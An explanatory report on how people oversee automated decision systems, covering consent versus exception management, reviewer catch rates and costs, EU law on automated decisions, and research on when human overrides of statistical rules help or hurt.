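# Human oversight of automated decisions: when people accept batch automation and when they override it

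## How people and automation share a decision

Hospitals, retailers, insurers, public offices, airlines and software companies all depend on people to oversee what automated systems do or propose to do. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which checks how EU institutions handle personal data, defines this oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. The EDPS warns that adding a person does not by itself improve outcomes. Outcomes also depend a good deal on how the work reaches that person.

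For example, an automated system in a company's accounts department might read supplier invoices and propose 1,000 payments to a clerk. Ten of the payments are wrong. Some are duplicates, and the rest are for the wrong amount. The clerk does not know how many are wrong or which ones.

An operator supervises the system and can accept, change or stop what it does. An operator whose task is to approve or reject payments is also a reviewer. She accepts a payment when she lets it go out as proposed, and she overrides the system when she acts against it, for instance by rejecting a payment or correcting the amount. If she approves 1,000 payments with one click, she has given a batch approval, a single decision that settles many actions together. If she sets a rule that the system may pay any invoice under $200 from a known supplier, she has given a standing permission, which approves a class of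 future actions before anyone has seen them. If she switches off the approval screen because she finds it tiresome, she has bypassed the check. Unlike an override, which deals with one case, a bypass also removes the check from future cases.

### Consent, exception and the levels of automation

The clerk's queue uses management by consent, in which the automation may act only after a person agrees. Her employer could instead use management by exception, in which the system would pay every invoice at five o'clock unless she had stopped it. Airliners have used both. In its early years, the Airbus A320 would not begin a programmed descent from cruising altitude until a pilot took an enabling action. Apart from steps like this, flight management computers of the same period would fly an entire programmed route unless the crew changed it.

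*Automation management strategies* surveyed 206 airline pilots, who strongly preferred management by consent, in which automation acts only after the pilot approves. The reason they cited most was control. When time pressure or workload was high, or the task was of low importance, their preference shifted toward management by exception, in which automation acts unless the pilot overrides it.

Management by exception is much older than computers. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (1999), trace it to early writers on industrial management, including Frederick Taylor. In 1911 Taylor advised that a manager should receive only condensed reports, in which an assistant had already marked the unusually good and unusually bad results. In an automated system a computer does the assistant's job, but deciding what counts as an exception is difficult. Dekker and Woods put air traffic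 controllers, pilots and dispatchers through simulated incidents in a future system where aircraft would choose their own routes and controllers would step in only when there was trouble. Stepping in early was hard to justify because it reduced airspace capacity, and hard to carry out because of the extra workload. If controllers waited, they had to take over a situation that was already deteriorating.

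A computer that flags exceptions does not remove the dilemma of when to intervene, because somebody has to choose its threshold, and the threshold usually turns out to be too early or too late. In Dekker and Woods's terms, an aircraft off its expected path is an anomaly, and it becomes an exception only if the crews involved are failing to deal with it or soon will be. Deciding that requires a judgment about other people's competence, which is hard to express as a number.

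The best-known scale of such arrangements is Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation, which came out of their review of the remote control of undersea vehicles, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978). At level 1 the person does everything. At levels 2 to 4 the machine offers a full set of options, then a shorter list, then a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, which is management by consent. At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto before the machine acts, a form of management by exception. From level 7 upward the machine acts first. It always informs the person at level 7, does so on request at level 8, and does so at its own discretion at level 9. At level 10 it ignores the person altogether.

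Batch approval is hard to place on this scale. A clerk who approves 1,000 unread payments with one click is formally at level 5, since no money moved until she agreed, yet the outcome is the same as if she had not been there. Under a sensible EDPS rule, an organisation should treat a system as though it were operating autonomously when operators rely heavily on its recommendations. A standing permission is more transparent, because everyone can see that it moves a class of actions up to level 7 or beyond.

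A single scale is also a poor fit for a system that is highly automatic only in some respects. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) separated four kinds of work that a machine can take over, each with its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The invoice system reads and analyses documents unaided but waits for permission to pay. Parasuraman and colleagues also stressed that automation changes human work rather than merely replacing it. The clerk now checks payments instead of entering them, which requires a different sort of attention.

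A person may have less power to override automation in practice than they do formally. Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, uses "authority" for an automated system's capacity to override or block the person. In 1994, the copilot of an Airbus A300-600 approaching Nagoya, Japan, accidentally engaged the autopilot's go-around mode. The autopilot trimmed the aircraft to climb while the crew tried to land, and its design did not let them overpower it by pushing against the controls. The aircraft stalled and crashed, killing 264 people. Ordinary obstacles are more common. In one study of pilots that Olson cites, more than 75% of the reported problems with overriding automation came from difficulty reprogramming it rather than difficulty taking manual control.

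### Misuse and disuse

Relying too much on automation is usually called misuse, and neglecting or underusing it is called disuse, terms that come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty misused automation when they did not intervene after the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course until it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills showed disuse when they rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. The same paper uses a third term, abuse, for designers and managers automating a function without regard to the effect on the people who must supervise it. Misuse overlaps with automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output instead of checking it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) divides this bias into failing to act because no alert came and following a mistaken alert.

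Parasuraman and Riley blame much disuse on false alarms, and the false alarms on designers who forget how rare the problem is. Suppose the company adds software that flags suspicious invoices in the clerk's queue. It flags nine of the ten wrong invoices and only 5% of the 990 right ones. But 5% of 990 is about 50, so the clerk sees about 59 flags, of which roughly five in six are false. If she starts ignoring the flags because most are false, she will also pay nine wrong invoices.

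### Four outcomes, and why the approval rate hides them

A proposed action is either right or wrong, and the reviewer either accepts or overrides it, so there are four possible outcomes. The reviewer's catch rate is the share of wrong actions she overrides. Overriding a right action is a false override.

Here are five clerks who might work through the same queue. The figures for the last two are rounded averages.

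| Clerk | Wrong, overridden | Wrong, accepted | Right, overridden | Right, accepted | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 10 | 0 | 0 | 990 | 99% |
| Inattentive | 0 | 10 | 0 | 990 | 100% |
| Unlucky | 0 | 10 | 10 | 980 | 99% |
| Suspicious | 8 | 2 | 157 | 833 | 83.5% |
| Lenient | 5 | 5 | 23 | 967 | 97.2% |

Suppose ten of 1,000 payments are bad. A clerk who rejects only those ten approves 99% of payments, and an inattentive clerk who approves everything approves 100%. An auditor who saw only these approval rates would have trouble telling which clerk was careful. A third clerk who rejects ten sound payments and approves all the bad ones also has a 99% approval rate, the same as the clerk who made no mistakes.

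Overall accuracy is no better a measure, since the clerk who approves everything is right 99% of the time. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), on running software agents that write code, notes that accuracy is also misleading for automated checks when most actions are harmless, and that even a low rate of false alarms can overwhelm the people who have to review them.

Signal detection theory offers a way to separate a reviewer's skill from her temperament. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies it to people checking AI-assisted work. Let s be the catch rate and f the false override rate, meaning the share of right actions that the reviewer overrides. Let z be the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, which turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations. Then

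sensitivity d′ = z(s) − z(f)

criterion = −½ [z(s) + z(f)]

Sensitivity (d′) measures how well a clerk tells wrong actions from right ones, and the criterion measures how much evidence she needs before rejecting one. The suspicious clerk catches 84% of errors and rejects 16% of sound payments, so her d′ is 1 − (−1) = 2 and her criterion is 0. The lenient clerk catches 50% of errors and rejects 2.3% of sound payments, so her d′ is 0 − (−2) = 2 and her criterion is 1. The two are equally good at telling errors from sound payments, but the suspicious clerk rejects more readily.

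*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* cautions that a test that counts only the errors caught rewards suspicion, so it would favor the suspicious clerk. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), in which the reviewers are language models, describes a severe case with a 99% catch rate and a 58% false override rate. In the clerk's queue, those rates would stop nearly every wrong payment, but also about 574 sound ones.

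Organisations can calculate an approval rate from the software's logs. To measure a catch rate, somebody has to find out afterwards which payments were wrong, or plant known errors and check whether reviewers catch them. This is probably why organisations report approval rates much more often than catch rates.

The word "override" also needs care when the evidence comes from medicine. In hospitals, overriding an alert means going ahead despite a warning, as when a doctor prescribes a drug after the software warns of an interaction. In most other settings, an override stops or changes what the system chose. A 90% override rate in a hospital therefore means that most prescriptions that drew a warning went through, whereas in an accounts department it would mean that most proposed payments were stopped or changed. In both settings, an override is false if the automated output (the warning or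 the proposed payment) was right.

### When review pays

Even a skilled reviewer may cost more than she saves. Let p be the error rate, the chance that a given action is wrong. Let M be the loss from a missed error, F the loss from a false override, and c the cost of reviewing one action. Without review, the expected loss per action is p·M. With review, three things contribute to the loss: the errors she misses, p·(1−s)·M; the right actions she overrides, (1−p)·f·F; and her time, c. Review helps when the first total is larger than the second, which simplifies to

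p·s·M > (1−p)·f·F + c

The left side is the loss she prevents, and the right side is the loss she causes plus her wages. The calculation assumes that a caught error does no further damage.

For the invoices, p, the share of payments that are wrong, is 0.01. Suppose the clerk catches 70% of wrong payments and overrides 2% of right ones. A wrong payment costs the company $500, a needless rejection costs $20 in phone calls and late fees, and each check takes ninety seconds, or $1 of the clerk's time. Review then prevents an average loss of 0.01 × 0.7 × 500 = $3.50 per payment and costs 0.99 × 0.02 × 20 + 1, or about $1.40. It saves about $2.10 per payment, or $2,100 over the queue of 1,000. Checking the whole queue takes 25 hours, so the company will need more than one clerk if such a queue arrives every day.

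The result is fairly sensitive to these figures. With the others fixed, review is no longer worthwhile if the catch rate falls below about 28%, or if a better system makes three errors per thousand instead of ten, even though the clerk is as good at catching errors as before. Clicking "approve all" without reading the batch does not make review worthwhile, because it brings both c and s close to zero.

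*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives a simpler rule for software that must decide case by case whether to act or ask a person. It should ask whenever its chance of being right is below 1 − (labour cost ÷ error cost). If an error costs four times as much as asking, the software should ask whenever it is less than 75% sure. This is the condition above for a perfect reviewer (s = 1 and f = 0). For the invoices, the simpler rule would send the clerk any payment with less than a 99.8% chance of being right. Using her actual catch rate and false override rate lowers the threshold to about 99.6%, because a fallible reviewer is worth consulting slightly less often.

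The inequality treats s as a fixed number, but it may well vary. Approval fatigue, the decline in scrutiny as a person answers more requests, would lower s as the queue grows. In a simulation in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026), s falls enough that sending every action to a person is less safe than sending only some. The inequality also leaves out the value of having someone who can answer for a decision, which some advocates of human review consider important for its own sake.

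### Four positions

Much of the disagreement about oversight concerns the size of these quantities and who should bear the loss when a decision turns out badly. Some people argue that a person should approve every action before it takes effect, because a mistake is easiest to stop then. Others argue that people should override less, because they too often replace a good automated decision with a worse one, and that they should step in mainly when they have private information, meaning relevant facts that the system lacks. Advocates of selective review would keep the escalation rate, the share of actions sent to a person, low enough for reviewers to give real attention to the cases where they could change the outcome. Still others argue that no individual reviewer can handle this responsibility alone, so the institutions that build, buy and regulate automated systems should be responsible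 for showing that oversight works and for repairing the damage when it fails.

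## The case for human approval of every action

People who want a human to approve every action argue first that the human may have information the software cannot get. Suppose a supplier phones the clerk one morning to say it sent the wrong invoice. The system has already checked the invoice, found no errors and proposed to pay it. Under management by consent, the clerk rejects the payment when it reaches her. Under management by exception, she has to find it before five o'clock, and if a standing permission covers that supplier, she may never see it. Private information like this matters more when the decision concerns a person. A system that checks welfare claims can compare documents, but as the EDPS points out, a claimant may be in hardship that no document records.

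An operator may also recognise a case that the designers did not foresee. Olson argues that designers cannot anticipate every situation in which a pilot might have good reason to override, and describes a 1995 crash near Cali, Colombia. Air traffic control had cleared a Boeing 757 to fly direct to a point called Rozo, and the crew entered "R" in the flight management computer. In the computer's database, R stood for a beacon near Bogotá, about 100 miles in the opposite direction. A human colleague would probably have asked why the captain wanted to turn away from the airport. The computer turned the aircraft almost all the way around as it descended among mountains, and it crashed. The accident is an awkward example for advocates of human approval, though, because the crew had entered the command themselves and took almost a minute to notice the turn.

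Having the system refer only unusual cases to a person would require less human review, but it works only if the system can identify those cases. The EDPS warns that many systems cannot reliably assess the limits of their own capability, and that even a system that registers high uncertainty may have no mechanism for handing over the decision. If people instead check a sample afterwards, the decisions have already taken effect, and nobody reviews the cases outside the sample. In principle, requiring approval of every action avoids both problems. The EDPS does not go that far, and accepts sampling where volumes are high, provided that organisations examine risky or low-confidence cases more closely.

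Someone also has to answer for the outcome. An airline captain is legally and morally responsible for the flight, and Olson describes a "double bind" in which operators have this kind of responsibility but cannot take all the control actions they need. He cites research from several fields that links this mismatch to poor performance. A right of consent gives the responsible person the missing authority, since nothing happens until she agrees. It also identifies who approved the decision, which helps an affected person to complain but may equally help an organisation to blame the clerk for a software fault.

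One argument for human approval applies even when the reviewer catches no errors. Someone refused a bank loan may feel that another person owes them individual consideration, even if the software is more accurate than any loan officer. Barot (2024), in *Human supervision and decision-support systems*, adds that some decisions, particularly in the courts, require more than an estimate of likelihood because the decision-maker must also weigh ethical concerns, social context and long-term consequences. This argument is weak for most supplier invoices but fairly strong for credit, benefits and bail.

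### What pilots want

The airline pilots may have preferred management by consent partly because automation had surprised 78.2% of those surveyed. A pilot who must agree before the automation acts at least learns what it is about to do. Many also complained that automation was too easy to override, too difficult to override, or both.

The survey measured pilots' preferences and did not test whether they catch more errors when the automation has to ask for consent. Time pressure and high workload, which shifted the pilots toward management by exception, are also conditions in which people monitor automation badly. In a simulator study that Olson completed in 1999, time pressure significantly reduced pilots' ability to detect problems in the way automation carried out air traffic clearances. So pilots may be most willing to give up consent when they are least likely to notice a problem. A defender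 of consent could reply that the pilots also gave it up for less critical tasks, which is a sensible way to save attention, but that reply concedes that some actions do not need approval.

### What European law requires

European law supports parts of this case, but it does not require a person to approve every automated action. The closest rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Barot lists the exceptions: the person has consented, a contract makes the automated processing necessary, or a law expressly allows it. In the first two cases, the person can still contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene, so a person reviews the decision on request, after the system has made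 it.

The article requires more than a nominal reviewer. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores to banks. A bank employee formally made each lending decision, but as Barot recounts the case, employees relied on the score so systematically that the Court treated the score itself as an automated decision. By the same reasoning, batch approval of decisions about people would seem to count as automated when nobody reads the individual cases. Plaintiffs in the United States allege that the health insurer Cigna has approved decisions this way.

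Article 22 may change. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes the present rule as a general ban with listed exceptions and says the European Commission wants to move away from the ban and make automated decisions easier. Member states seem to have resisted. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, found that an early compromise text among the governments appeared to drop the proposed changes to Article 22. The governments settled their negotiating position in October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations with the European Parliament come next. The existing article applies until those negotiations produce a new law.

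The EU's AI Act takes a different approach. Its Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, including many that companies and public bodies use in hiring, lending and welfare. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must supply such a system in a form that enables the people overseeing it, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
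- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop it safely, with a stop button or something similar.

These are powers to intervene, and a system could provide all of them under management by exception. The article requires advance approval only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. However, EU or national law can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match could do serious harm.

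The AI Act's duty concerning automation bias is weak. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on providers does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. For example, a clerk who has watched a training video about automation bias still has 1,000 payments in her queue. Ben Green, a prominent critic of human oversight rules, goes further, arguing that people cannot provide the oversight such rules require.

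The high-risk duties do not apply yet either. Those for areas such as hiring and credit were due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national enforcement arrangements were running late. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. Systems put on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A benefits office that installs a high-risk system in November 2027 could therefore run it for more than two and a half years before Article 14 applied.

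### What real intervention needs

Effective oversight requires more than the legal right to override. The EDPS adopts four conditions from earlier research: the system must give operators a way to intervene, and operators must have the relevant information, be free to act on it, and try to protect the people the decisions affect, as their role requires. The EDPS gives the organisation much of the responsibility for meeting these conditions.

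Polish job centres show what happens when human reviewers lack real authority to override. Between 2014 and 2019, they used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories, each with its own level of support. Advisers were formally allowed to override the result, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides for fear of scrutiny from above. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, a self-assessment tool published in May 2026, recommends that an operator's task description explicitly mention the power to override. It also recommends "stop-the-line" authority, which lets operators halt the whole system, without risk of reprisal, when they suspect a systemic fault.

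The authority to override a automated decision does not help much if the employer rewards staff for not using it. Under Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, software compared tax data with the income that welfare recipients had reported, and issued debt notices where the two differed. Staff could stop a notice, but management set volume targets, and many employees processed notices without properly reviewing them. The EDPS also cites experiments with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, who were no more likely to follow an AI system's fair recommendations than its unfair ones and tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. This is a serious problem for the argument from individual consideration, because the reviewer who is supposed to consider the applicant works for an organization whose interests can conflict with the applicant's.

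A competent operator knows how the system can fail. In 2009 ice blocked the airspeed sensors of an Air France Airbus over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disengaged. The crew had too little training in flying manually in such conditions and did not recognise that the aircraft had stalled. All 228 people on board died. The EDPS recommends showing operators real examples of failure, because research has found that exposure to failures in training can reduce automation bias. Its checklist also includes periodic tests of how well operators decide without the system.

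Social media moderators often have only seconds to judge a post that software has flagged. The EDPS recommends that reviewers have a maximum workload for each shift, no other duties during oversight work, and breaks after demanding decisions.

Better information is harder to specify. The EDPS checklist asks for confidence scores and plain-language reasons, but reasons can mislead. In an experiment with 220 clinicians that the EDPS describes, a simple explanation attached to a wrong recommendation led them to choose the right antidepressant less often. One remedy is to have operators record their own judgment before they see the system's. This protects their independence, but they then do much of the work the automation was supposed to save.

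Operators also need an override they can use under pressure. The checklist calls for override controls that are easy to reach, and for every override to be recorded and later analysed. These records would let an organisation count false overrides, which it cannot do from the total number of overrides alone.

### When the system needs rescuing

The EDPS says that a system that needs frequent human intervention to work correctly or avoid harm should not go into production until its owners have dealt with the risks. Suppose 300 of the clerk's 1,000 payments were wrong instead of ten. If she still caught 70% of the errors, she would stop 210 wrong payments instead of seven. But 90 would still go out, at a cost of $45,000, so the company would do better to fix the software.

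Human approval is hardest to do well when a system is usually right, because people tend to become less vigilant when failures are rare. The EDPS acknowledges this problem and suggests borrowing a method from airport security, where software inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable intervals and immediately tells screeners whether they caught them. The method keeps people alert and measures their catch rate. Human approval may well be worth the effort where errors are very costly or impossible to undo. If one payment in 1,000 were wrong and each error cost $100,000, a clerk who caught 70% of the errors would prevent an average loss of $70 per payment.

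### What the position assumes

The practical case for universal approval depends on reviewers noticing errors. On the original figures, the clerk has to catch at least 28% of wrong payments for her review to pay for itself. She has to maintain that rate to the end of a long queue, even when errors are rare. Evidence that catch rates fall sharply under these conditions would greatly weaken the case.

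It also depends on reviewers having enough time. If the clerk has to clear 1,000 payments alone in an eight-hour day, she has about 29 seconds for each, roughly a third of what a proper check takes. The argument from individual consideration also depends on this, because someone who approves a refusal without reading it has not considered the applicant.

Finally, the argument for human approval assumes that reviewers override for good reasons. If they do, they should override more often when they have information the system lacks or when the system can't handle the case, and their overrides should lead to better results than the system's choices would have. If they mostly override out of habit, distrust of software or loyalty to their employer's targets, requiring their approval could make decisions worse.

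## The case for limiting human overrides

People who want to limit overrides argue that if a tested rule predicts better on average than the people who use it, even if it is sometimes wrong, a person who departs from it is more likely to add an error than to remove one. They conclude that an organisation that wants accurate decisions should make overrides rare.

The evidence goes back to a 1928 study of 3,000 people on parole in Illinois, which Grove and Meehl (1996) describe in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. The sociologist Burgess counted how many of 21 facts about each parolee, such as the type of crime and the number of previous offences, were favourable. Prison psychiatrists were slightly better than this count at predicting who would succeed on parole, but they were much worse at predicting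 who would fail and left many cases undecided.

In a 1954 book, the psychologist Paul Meehl gathered 16 to 20 comparisons like this, depending on how strictly one chose them. In all but one, the statistical prediction was about as accurate as the human one or better. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes his warning that nearly all the studies predicted success in training, reoffending, or recovery from serious mental illness.

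One study in the book comes close to testing overrides. Fourteen counsellors predicted the first-year grades of 543 college students after interviewing each of them for about an hour. An equation made the same predictions from only an aptitude score and the student's rank in high school. Eleven counsellors did worse than the equation, and the other three did not do significantly better. Seeing the equation's predictions brought the weakest counsellors up to the level of the best. But counsellors who knew its predictions probably didn't improve on them, since they still tended to be less accurate than the equation, although this result was only borderline significant.

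In 1996 Grove and Meehl drew on 136 studies comparing formulas with human judgment in medical diagnosis, job performance, parole, bankruptcy and many other areas. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64 studies, the two were roughly equal in 64, and the human was clearly more accurate in eight. A clear difference meant a gap about as large as 60% correct versus 50%. In most studies the people had all the information the formula had and more, and the formula never had more than they did. Experience and professional training made little difference.

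On average, statistical methods are only modestly more accurate than clinical judgment. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) puts the advantage at about 10%, and *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), which covers 67 studies in mental health, reports only "somewhat greater accuracy". Grove and Meehl count equal accuracy in the formula's favor because the formula is usually cheaper. Meehl estimated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a clerk apply a formula. None of this evidence supports a vendor's system that nobody has compared with the staff who would use it.

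### The broken leg

Meehl raised the best-known exception himself. Suppose a formula gives Professor X an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday night, but the researcher then learns that the professor broke his leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast. It would be absurd to stick with 84%. The broken leg is the most useful kind of private information because it is decisive and too rare for anyone to have built into the formula. Other such facts may each be rare too, but together they could affect a sizeable share of cases.

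Grove and Meehl accept the example but deny that it justifies most overrides. Their argument is arithmetical. Take a yes-or-no prediction. When the person and the formula agree, they are right or wrong together. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right. Let q be the share of cases where they disagree, and h the share of those disagreements in which the person is right. Then

person's accuracy − formula's accuracy = q·h − q·(1 − h) = q(2h − 1)

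If the formula is more accurate overall, the left side is negative, so h must be below one half. Suppose a formula is right in 75% of parole cases, a parole board is right in 70%, and they disagree in 15%. Then h is one third, and two-thirds of the board's departures from the formula are mistakes. Grove and Meehl think people fail to notice this because they remember the cases where an override could have corrected the formula's error but forget those where it would have caused one.

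Some mistakes are often worse than others, but the argument treats them all as equally bad. The clerk with the invoices catches seven of her ten wrong payments and also rejects about 20 sound ones, so only about a quarter of her overrides are right. A correct override saves $500 and a false one costs $20, so, leaving her time aside, her overrides save money as long as more than about 4% of them are right. On Grove and Meehl's count she should still stop overriding, because she adds more mistakes than she removes. An advocate of fewer overrides could answer that the company should build the cost of each kind of mistake into the software, which would then hold back doubtful payments itself. That is a good answer if the software can identify which payments are doubtful.

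Grove and Meehl also concede that h is an average over different kinds of disagreement. In many of them, perhaps most, the person has no special knowledge and is weighing the same facts as the formula, but less well and less consistently. Many such poor departures could outweigh a few good ones. If so, persuading people to give up their broken-leg overrides would make decisions worse, because they would lose the good departures and keep making the poor ones. Grove and Meehl propose teaching people that the formula usually does better than they do, and having them set a high threshold for departing from it. In 1996 they knew of no study that had tested this.

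The example suggests that an override should rest on a fact that is easy to verify and clearly affects the case at hand. Anyone can verify that a man is in a hip cast, and nobody disputes that it will change his plans for the evening. When a supplier phones to say it sent the wrong invoice, the clerk has nearly as good a reason to override. Her feeling that the supplier has become careless lately is hard to verify and is weak evidence about this invoice.

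### Why people override anyway

Part of the explanation is that people generally give their own judgment more weight than advice, even when the advice comes from another person. *Advice taking in medical decision making* describes this as one of the most consistent findings in research on advice. A doctor who discounts a colleague's opinion will probably discount a computer's as well.

Some people also judge algorithms more harshly than they judge other people. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments on this. In the first, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers and used information from applications to predict how well real students had done. A statistical model made predictions from the same data. Before the main task, one group saw the model's predictions for 15 students alongside the true results. Another group made predictions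 and saw how accurate they were, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their pay for ten more students, at $1 for each prediction within five percentiles of the truth. The model's predictions earned $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for the participants' own.

People who had seen the model make predictions were less likely to bet on it. This also happened when participants ranked US states by number of airline passengers, where their error was almost twice the model's. Across the five experiments, 83% of those who saw both sets of predictions saw the model do better, yet this group was among the least likely to choose it. Seeing the model's errors lowered confidence in the model in all four experiments that made the comparison, but seeing the human's larger errors lowered confidence in the human in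 only one.

These experiments are better evidence about whether people will adopt a system than about which of its outputs they will reject. The participants were online workers and young people in a university laboratory, and those in the first experiment made one choice that covered ten predictions. An operator decides case by case and may have years of experience.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite tendency: people relied more on advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. Other researchers, asked to guess the result, had predicted aversion. The two papers partly agree, since participants in the 2015 experiments who had not seen the model make mistakes were also fairly confident in it. In *Algorithm appreciation*, the preference weakened when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and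 their own, and when they had expertise in forecasting. Both conditions apply to many operators. Experienced professionals relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, which reduced their accuracy. This is evidence against assuming that experts know when to override.

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), the largest recent attempt to explain the difference, is a meta-analysis of 163 studies with 82,078 participants. It finds that people slightly prefer AI, by 0.27 standard deviations, when they believe it is more capable than a human and see no need for the decision to be personalised. If either condition fails, they prefer humans by 0.50 standard deviations. According to MIT Sloan (2025), people readily turn to AI to forecast stock trends but may want a doctor to diagnose skin cancer even if the AI is more accurate. On this account, the invoice clerk may be inclined to accept too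 much, while a caseworker deciding on a family's benefits may be inclined to override too much. But the meta-analysis measures people's preferences and beliefs about AI, so an employer cannot use it to judge whether either of them is right.

*When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, the American Marketing Association's summary of a second meta-analysis, reports that people prefer human advice when they must decide whether to follow it, but show no significant preference when they only judge its content. The preference for humans is weaker when the decision has little personal relevance. In a laboratory experiment reported in *When it really matters* (2026), people were similarly less willing to use an algorithm when the decision was especially important, even though the algorithm was recognisably better than a human expert. If operators behave the same way at work, they will reject good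 advice most often when doing so causes the most harm.

### Letting people change a little

If people avoid a good algorithm because they cannot correct it, letting them correct it slightly may be worth a small loss of accuracy. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested this with 288 people who predicted high school students' percentiles on a maths test. All of them knew that a statistical model's predictions were available and were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Among those who had to choose between their own predictions and the model's unchanged ones, only 32% chose the model. The share was 76% among those who could move each of the model's predictions by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% among those who could replace 10 of its 20 predictions with any number.

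People who could adjust each of the model's predictions by up to 10 percentiles changed them by only 4.7 on average. Among people who had to use the model's predictions unchanged or not at all, those who made their own predictions without seeing the model's differed from it by 18.7 percentiles. The groups with some freedom to adjust were more accurate and earned more, mainly because more of them relied on the model. A later experiment found that the size of the permitted adjustment hardly affected how many people chose the model, so an employer could keep it small.

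A limit on the size of changes is harder to apply to a decision with only two answers, such as the clerk's choice to approve or reject an invoice. Her employer could instead give her a quota of overrides. But the participants who could replace 10 predictions replaced 8.5 on average, and they made larger changes than the people with a limit on size. A quota may encourage people to use it up. The clerk would also be unable to correct every error on a day when the system made more errors than her quota allowed.

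Kawaguchi (2019), in *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?*, studied a drinks vending machine business where an algorithm recommended which products to stock. Workers were reluctant to follow it on average, but became more willing once it incorporated their own forecasts. There are at least two possible reasons. Workers may have trusted the recommendations more because they had a part in them, as the adjustment experiments would suggest. Or their forecasts may have contained private information, such as news that a nearby factory was about to close, which improved the recommendations and gave workers less reason to depart from them. The difference matters to an employer because only the second makes the stocking decisions better in themselves.

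Workers who adopted the algorithm used it mostly on machines with volatile sales and avoided using it on busy ones. This looks similar to the laboratory finding about important decisions, although workers may also know busy machines well enough not to need advice.

Other ways of reducing overrides don't require conceding anything to the operator. *Interaction Context is Key* (Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe, 2025), a meta-analysis of experiments, identifies two especially promising ones: telling people how many others found the algorithm useful, and describing the task in more objective terms. An employer could use either just as easily to get people to accept a bad algorithm.

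### Which overrides to allow

Even if the rule is better on average, critics of this position can object that the average does not identify which overrides are wrong. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) set out the problem formally in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges. A risk assessment tool predicts from recorded facts, such as age and criminal history. A judge predicts from those facts, from private information, and from noise, such as fatigue or a defendant's demeanour. An override prompted by private information may well be an improvement, but one prompted by noise usually won't be. A judge may do worse than the tool overall because of noise and still have valuable private information. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find little evidence about when judges' overrides help, although researchers have begun to study this in bail and in retail.

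Average accuracy can also hide arbitrary differences in individual scores. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), Lee, Alvero and colleagues built two models to score applicants to a selective American university. The models were about equally accurate, yet they put more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For each of 19,545 applications, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers would see. A higher score made no meaningful difference to an applicant's chance of admission. If the officers had been required to follow the score, some applicants' admission would have depended on which of two about equally accurate models the university used. But admissions decisions have no agreed right answer, so the experiment does not show that the officers' own judgment was better.

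Defenders of the position reply that they can permit overrides selectively. Suppose the parole board hears 1,000 cases, departs from the formula in 150, and is right in 50 of those. In 30 of the departures, the board can cite a verifiable fact that the formula lacked, and it is right in 27 of them. In the other 120, it is right in only 23. The formula alone gets 750 cases right, and the board with full discretion gets 700. If the board may depart only in the 30 cases with a verifiable fact, the total rises to 774. Compared with this selective rule, a ban on overrides would get 24 fewer cases right, and full discretion would get 74 fewer.

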